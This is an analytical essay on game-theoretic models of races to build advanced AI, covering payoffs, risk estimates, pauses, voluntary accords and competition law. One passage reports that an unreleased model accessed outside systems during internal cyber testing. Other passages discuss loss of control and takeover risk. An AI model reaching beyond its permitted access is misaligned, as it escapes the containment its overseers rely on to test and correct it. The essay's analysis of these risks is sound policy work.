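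Their model has two firms that can each run a trial now or later. Suppose a trial costs 1 and has an even chance of success, success is worth 4, and the market has room for both drugs. One firm's success raises the other's chance to 90 per cent, and its failure lowers it to 10 per cent. Waiting reduces a firm's payoff by a tenth. In the equilibrium where both firms choose at random, each starts immediately with probability 74 per cent when half of all results become public and 37 per cent when all of them do.

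Bobtcheff and colleagues' model predicts the opposite, partly because its firms can look for faults before investing and partly because the second firm to invest gets nothing. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a firm must invest to produce any evidence, and the other firm can still profit by investing later.

The comparison before and after 2017 cannot rule out other causes, such as rising costs, and Cunningham and colleagues call it suggestive. Stronger evidence comes from trials that had finished but not yet reported results. After the rule took effect, but not before, firms were less likely to start a phase II trial when there were many such trials of related drugs.

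Delaying a drug that works harms patients, but delaying a dangerous technology could help if developers were waiting for the results of a rival's safety tests. Someone still has to test first, though, and if the test itself could cause a disaster, waiting would not protect the others.

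## Whether these payoffs describe AI developers

Researchers who apply these games to advanced AI disagree about which one the developers are playing. Much of the disagreement is about the payoff for rushing while the rival is careful, and that payoff depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be.

### When acceleration pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to AGI. One of them is certain to get there first. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risk of misuse, conflict or losing control of the system.

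A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than the left-hand side, the game is a trust dilemma. With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.25, the left-hand side is 1.5:

| Shared cost c | Both baseline | Accelerating alone | Baseline alone | Both accelerate | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
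| 1 | 7 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 4 | trust dilemma |

A country does better to accelerate if its rival does, however large c is, because the second country to accelerate adds no risk. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work could change. If each accelerating country added its own cost of more than 1.5, a country would do best to stay on the baseline path whatever its rival did.

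In a second version of the model, AGI arrives with a fixed probability in each round, and the countries earn interim returns until it does. If these returns are the same on both paths and each country responds to a breach by accelerating permanently, the formulas imply that restraint holds if c exceeds 1.5 times that probability. If the probability is 10 per cent, c has to exceed only 0.15.

The threat depends on fast detection. If a country takes six rounds to notice that its rival has accelerated, AGI has a 47 per cent chance of arriving in that time, and c has to exceed 0.70. Restraint is also harder to sustain if accelerating earns more before AGI arrives, which seems likely for companies that sell each new model.

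### Why winning alone may be worth little

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. They consider artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Advocates of an American race say that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and draw three consequences:

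- Rivals would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished.
- A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and they would have little time to develop ways of controlling it.
- The few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

They conclude that joint restraint is worth much more to a state than winning. In their illustration, joint restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, joint racing 1 and restraint alone 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did and contradict their text.) With the intended payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they think verification could work even if it were far from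 perfect.

The low threshold comes from the large gap between 10 and 2. If racing alone were worth 9.5, a state would need to be 67 per cent confident in its rival. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A government confident in its own safety methods might well value racing alone that highly. Leaders might also see power over their own country as a benefit.

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a state may build ASI even if it considers the technology dangerous. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds ASI and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers both outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead, but it would hold back if it put the chance of China building ASI below 10 per cent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple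 Risk of an AI Race*, say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. In this example, good evidence for that view could change American policy.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues include the possibility that a state would pause even if its rival raced. They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and let C be the cost of losing control, which can be many times larger. If the winner takes everything and racing carries their assumed 15 per cent risk, their formulas give these outcomes:

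| Situation | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | C below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Equal states, higher uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C below 0.8 | never | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| Leader ahead by 0.2, low uncertainty | C below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | never | above 3.6 |

Here σ measures uncertainty about the technology, and a higher value means luck matters more in who wins. Abraham and colleagues' model has no equivalent of the last column, because a country in that model always accelerates if its rival does. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses may still win, and if it does, its victory is safe.

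The assumed risk has a large effect on these results. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk, two equal states with low uncertainty could sustain a joint pause only if C were above 2.9. At a 30 per cent risk, C would need to exceed only 0.6. But the same increase in risk raises the threshold for pausing alone from about 5 to 21, because racers in this model gain speed in proportion to the risk they take, so a state that pauses alone falls further behind.

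Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent figure on surveys of AI researchers, which asked about bad outcomes from AI in general, not about how much racing adds to the risk. A pause in the model differs from a permanent ban because one state still wins eventually. Nobody would win under a ban, and a ban's appeal to each state would depend on how satisfied that state was with its present position.

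They argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because concern about AI is growing, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. But decision-makers' views matter more in this game, and some decision-makers see AI differently. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### Sabotage and cumulative risk

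States can also hold a rival back instead of speeding up themselves. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable.

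Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of the technology and AI systems with the wrong aims. A 3 per cent risk in each round, for example, compounds to 26 per cent over ten rounds. A government that considers the whole path may therefore see a reason to stop, even if the next step alone looks like a prisoner's dilemma.

Not everyone agrees that joint racing is worse than joint restraint. Sarah Kreps argues in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that faster development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues describe ways this might happen. For example, AI might help to monitor arms control or make fewer errors of judgement than people. If these benefits outweighed the dangers of haste, there would be no dilemma.

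The game can also change between building a technology and using it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, gives the example of nuclear weapons that cost 1 to build and let a state take 2 from an unarmed rival. A state that arms alone gains 1 and its rival loses 2, but each loses 1 if both arm, so the decision to build is a prisoner's dilemma. The decision to use the weapons can be a stag hunt, because each side may prefer peace as long as it expects the other to keep it.

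### How the estimate of disaster risk changes the game

Estimates of the risk vary enough to put developers in different games. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites figures from 5 to 75 per cent. Suppose a disaster would cost each country 10, as much as being first is worth in the example from Abraham and colleagues' model. The shared cost c is then 10 times the chance that acceleration causes a disaster:

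| Chance of disaster | Origin of the figure | Shared cost c | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10% | medians in surveys of AI researchers | 0.5 to 1 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | Roussel and colleagues' assumption | 1.5 | on the boundary |
| 25% | forecasters' estimate of an AI takeover by 2100 | 2.5 | trust dilemma |
| 75% | the AI Futures Project's scenario of development at full speed | 7.5 | trust dilemma |

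The figures are answers to different questions, and only the last is about developers going as fast as they can. The size of the disaster matters as much as its probability. If the loss were 30 instead of 10, the boundary would fall from 15 to 5 per cent. A government that counted only its own country's losses could therefore see a prisoner's dilemma while one that cared about future generations saw a trust dilemma, even if they agreed on the probability.

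If one country believes the risk is 5 per cent and the other 25 per cent, the first accelerates, and so does the second if it knows what the first believes.

### How much the contest adds to speed

Gan's paper, dated November 2026, estimates how much competition between companies could shorten the most dangerous period of AI development. The period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's model, three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain, and a laboratory that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

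Going slower gives safety research more time, so in the calibrated model an extra month usually lowers the total risk. Gan asks how much risk a month of delay would have to remove before a laboratory accepted it. Under a common rule, all three laboratories would accept the month if it reduced cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset the delay in profits. A laboratory acting alone counts only a third of the hazard its own research adds, which raises its requirement to 0.75 points. Fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3.

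| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four laboratories race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

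The racing speed is an assumption. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent risk from the AI Futures Project's scenario, assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability, and sets how strongly the prize rewards speed to produce that split. The paper therefore shows what would have to be true for competition to produce such a race, but it does not measure how much competition has sped up real companies.

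How much of the risk comes from the contest depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes. When the full-speed risk is 75 per cent, removing the prize for speed first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If laboratories first take into account all the hazard that their own research adds, removing the prize closes only another 39 per cent of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent, and it falls to 44 per cent when the full-speed risk is 25 per cent.

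If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, laboratories would choose the assumed speed even without a contest. They would spend at least half their computing power on capability just because they want profits sooner and ignore most of the harm to others. The median risk estimates in the surveys of AI researchers fall in this range, although the risk at full speed should be higher than these general estimates.

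Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule if they published every discovery about capability immediately, because everyone would share any progress and no laboratory could get ahead by going faster. Armstrong and colleagues reach a different result because, in their model, a laboratory that is level with its rival can still win by taking fewer precautions, so a discovery that helps the laggard catch up makes the race more dangerous. Gan's result does not carry over to partial openness, because a laboratory that delays publication or keeps a line of research private can again gain from speed. Published discoveries would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

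### A race without a single finish line

All these models have a winner, but AI developers may not be competing for one prize. Abraham and colleagues note that states, firms and researchers take part in "multiple, overlapping races", and that the United States may be concentrating on the most advanced models and China on putting them to use. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares the competition to an athletic contest with several events.

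The people running the companies also disagree about how far away the finish line is. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports on their debate at the World Economic Forum in January 2026.

Restraint is easier if no developer can win the race outright. In the example from Abraham and colleagues' model, if the value of second place rises from 4 to 9, the game becomes a trust dilemma once the shared cost exceeds 0.25, rather than 1.5. A developer that loses one round can also respond in the next. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that if AI improves gradually, other states can keep up and no state gains a decisive military advantage.

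Governments can start racing because they believe there is a finish line, whether or not one exists. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world will act as if A were far above B, and its rival has to respond.

### What developers say and do

AI developers' conduct alone is poor evidence of which game they are in. Tan observes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are increasing their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe, although standard investment theory predicts that they would wait. They would do this in either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma in which neither trusted the other.

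Executives' statements are just as ambiguous. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, and added that it would require international collaboration. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* concludes that the executives are trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. In a discussion that the World Economic Forum recorded at the same meeting, Amodei spoke of AI's "immense and grave risks" alongside its benefits for medicine.

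In either game, a developer would support a pause that bound everyone, because developers do better when all are careful than when all rush. It would be more informative to know whether the executives would keep to an unenforced pause if their rivals did too. Amodei's concern about enforcement suggests he doubts that every developer would, but his doubt may be about his rivals' payoffs and not his own.

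Company policies give more evidence of how a developer would respond to a rival. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks, that lets it adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology.

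OpenAI's clause resembles tit-for-tat, with conditions that make retaliation slower and more visible. A public announcement would make rivals less likely to misread a change in OpenAI's conduct. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the overall risk had increased. If other companies adopted similar clauses, a single reckless release could also lead them to weaken their safeguards. The wording may change too. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks, but by August the company was preparing another version.

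OpenAI has also slowed down without waiting for its rivals. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, while it strengthened its safeguards.

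In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a developer would never give up speed, whatever its rival did. But a company also has private reasons to fix a system that breaks out of its tests, such as to avoid legal liability and keep customers' trust. The pause therefore shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept delay after a visible failure. It is weaker evidence that one would accept delay to prevent a disaster that had given no warning and would mostly harm others.

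On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Gan, each company agreed to have internal safety controls, an internal team to check that those controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

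Gan therefore expects it to do little to slow the race. More safety work would still reduce the danger, but laboratories in the model would offset part of the benefit by going faster. If each laboratory had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the share used for capability would rise from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety work would reduce that chance to 4 per cent.

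A voluntary promise by one company to slow down would also have a limited effect. If one of the three laboratories cut its capability research to the level of the common rule, the others would slow from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk would fall to 57 per cent. This fall is about a quarter of what a rule binding all three would achieve.

### What developers can see of each other

Rivals can test each other's released models, but they see much less of what is still inside the laboratory. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The framework applies its risk assessments to externally deployed models. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law, but a rival cannot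 easily check them.

The incident that led to OpenAI's pause involved a model of this kind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a hidden AI model gives a firm a head start but creates no danger until the firm deploys it. If unreleased models can cause harm during testing, late observation has a further drawback, because rivals and regulators may not know about the danger while it is growing.

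Even an AI system that rivals can examine is hard to assess. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that evaluations of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could each conclude that they were ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, real developers fall somewhere between private and public knowledge of capability, and their estimates contain errors that the game model leaves out.

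The accord may do little to improve this, because it does not require the companies to publish their audit results. An auditor could find that a company had cut corners without its rivals hearing of it. The threat of retaliation in a repeated race would work better if the auditors told the other companies, or the public, whether each company had complied.

### What competition law allows

A competition authority may see companies that agree to go slower as a cartel. Improving a product more slowly can harm customers in the same way as producing less of it, even if the slower pace makes a disaster less likely.

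In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research and groups that develop standards. According to guidance Gan cites, the Department of Justice will assess qualifying arrangements under a *rule of reason*, weighing their effects on competition instead of treating them as automatically illegal. The accord's signatory companies plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan notes that the law firm Crowell & Moring has said this may raise competition concerns.

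The law is therefore likely to matter more for some kinds of information than for others. Sharing a test for dangerous behaviour reveals little about prices or production. To enforce a common pace, companies would need to know each other's computing power, training plans and release dates, and they could also use this information to avoid competing. They could instead give it to an independent body that reported only whether each company had complied, much as some cartels used a third party to keep members' figures private.

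Gan suggests treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless. In the model, a shared rule moves computing power from research to serving customers. Customers would have more access to existing models but would wait longer for better ones. The model does not include prices or demand, so it cannot be used to work out whether customers would gain overall.

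### More players than the models allow

Most of these games have two players, but several companies in at least two countries are developing advanced AI. In Gan's model, going from two laboratories to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 per cent if the total hazard at a given research share stays the same. If each new laboratory adds its own hazard, each may do less research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five laboratories.

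These calculations compare races with different fixed numbers of competitors. None includes a company that joins because the leaders have slowed down. Such a company would not have signed the leaders' agreement, and the more the agreement slowed the leaders, the more the newcomer could gain by ignoring it.

The models also treat each country as a single player. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide what their companies do, while Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may care more about the next election than about their country's long-term interest. Either a company or its government might want a limit that the other opposes.

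States and companies also have different ways to respond to a rival. A state can sabotage a foreign project or threaten to attack it, as in Root's model and Katzke and Futerman's argument, and no higher authority can punish it. A company has to obey the law, so its government can make rushing unprofitable by fining it or withholding permission to release a model. The United States could impose a common rule on American laboratories, but the rule would not bind developers in China, and American officials who feared being overtaken would have a reason to relax it.
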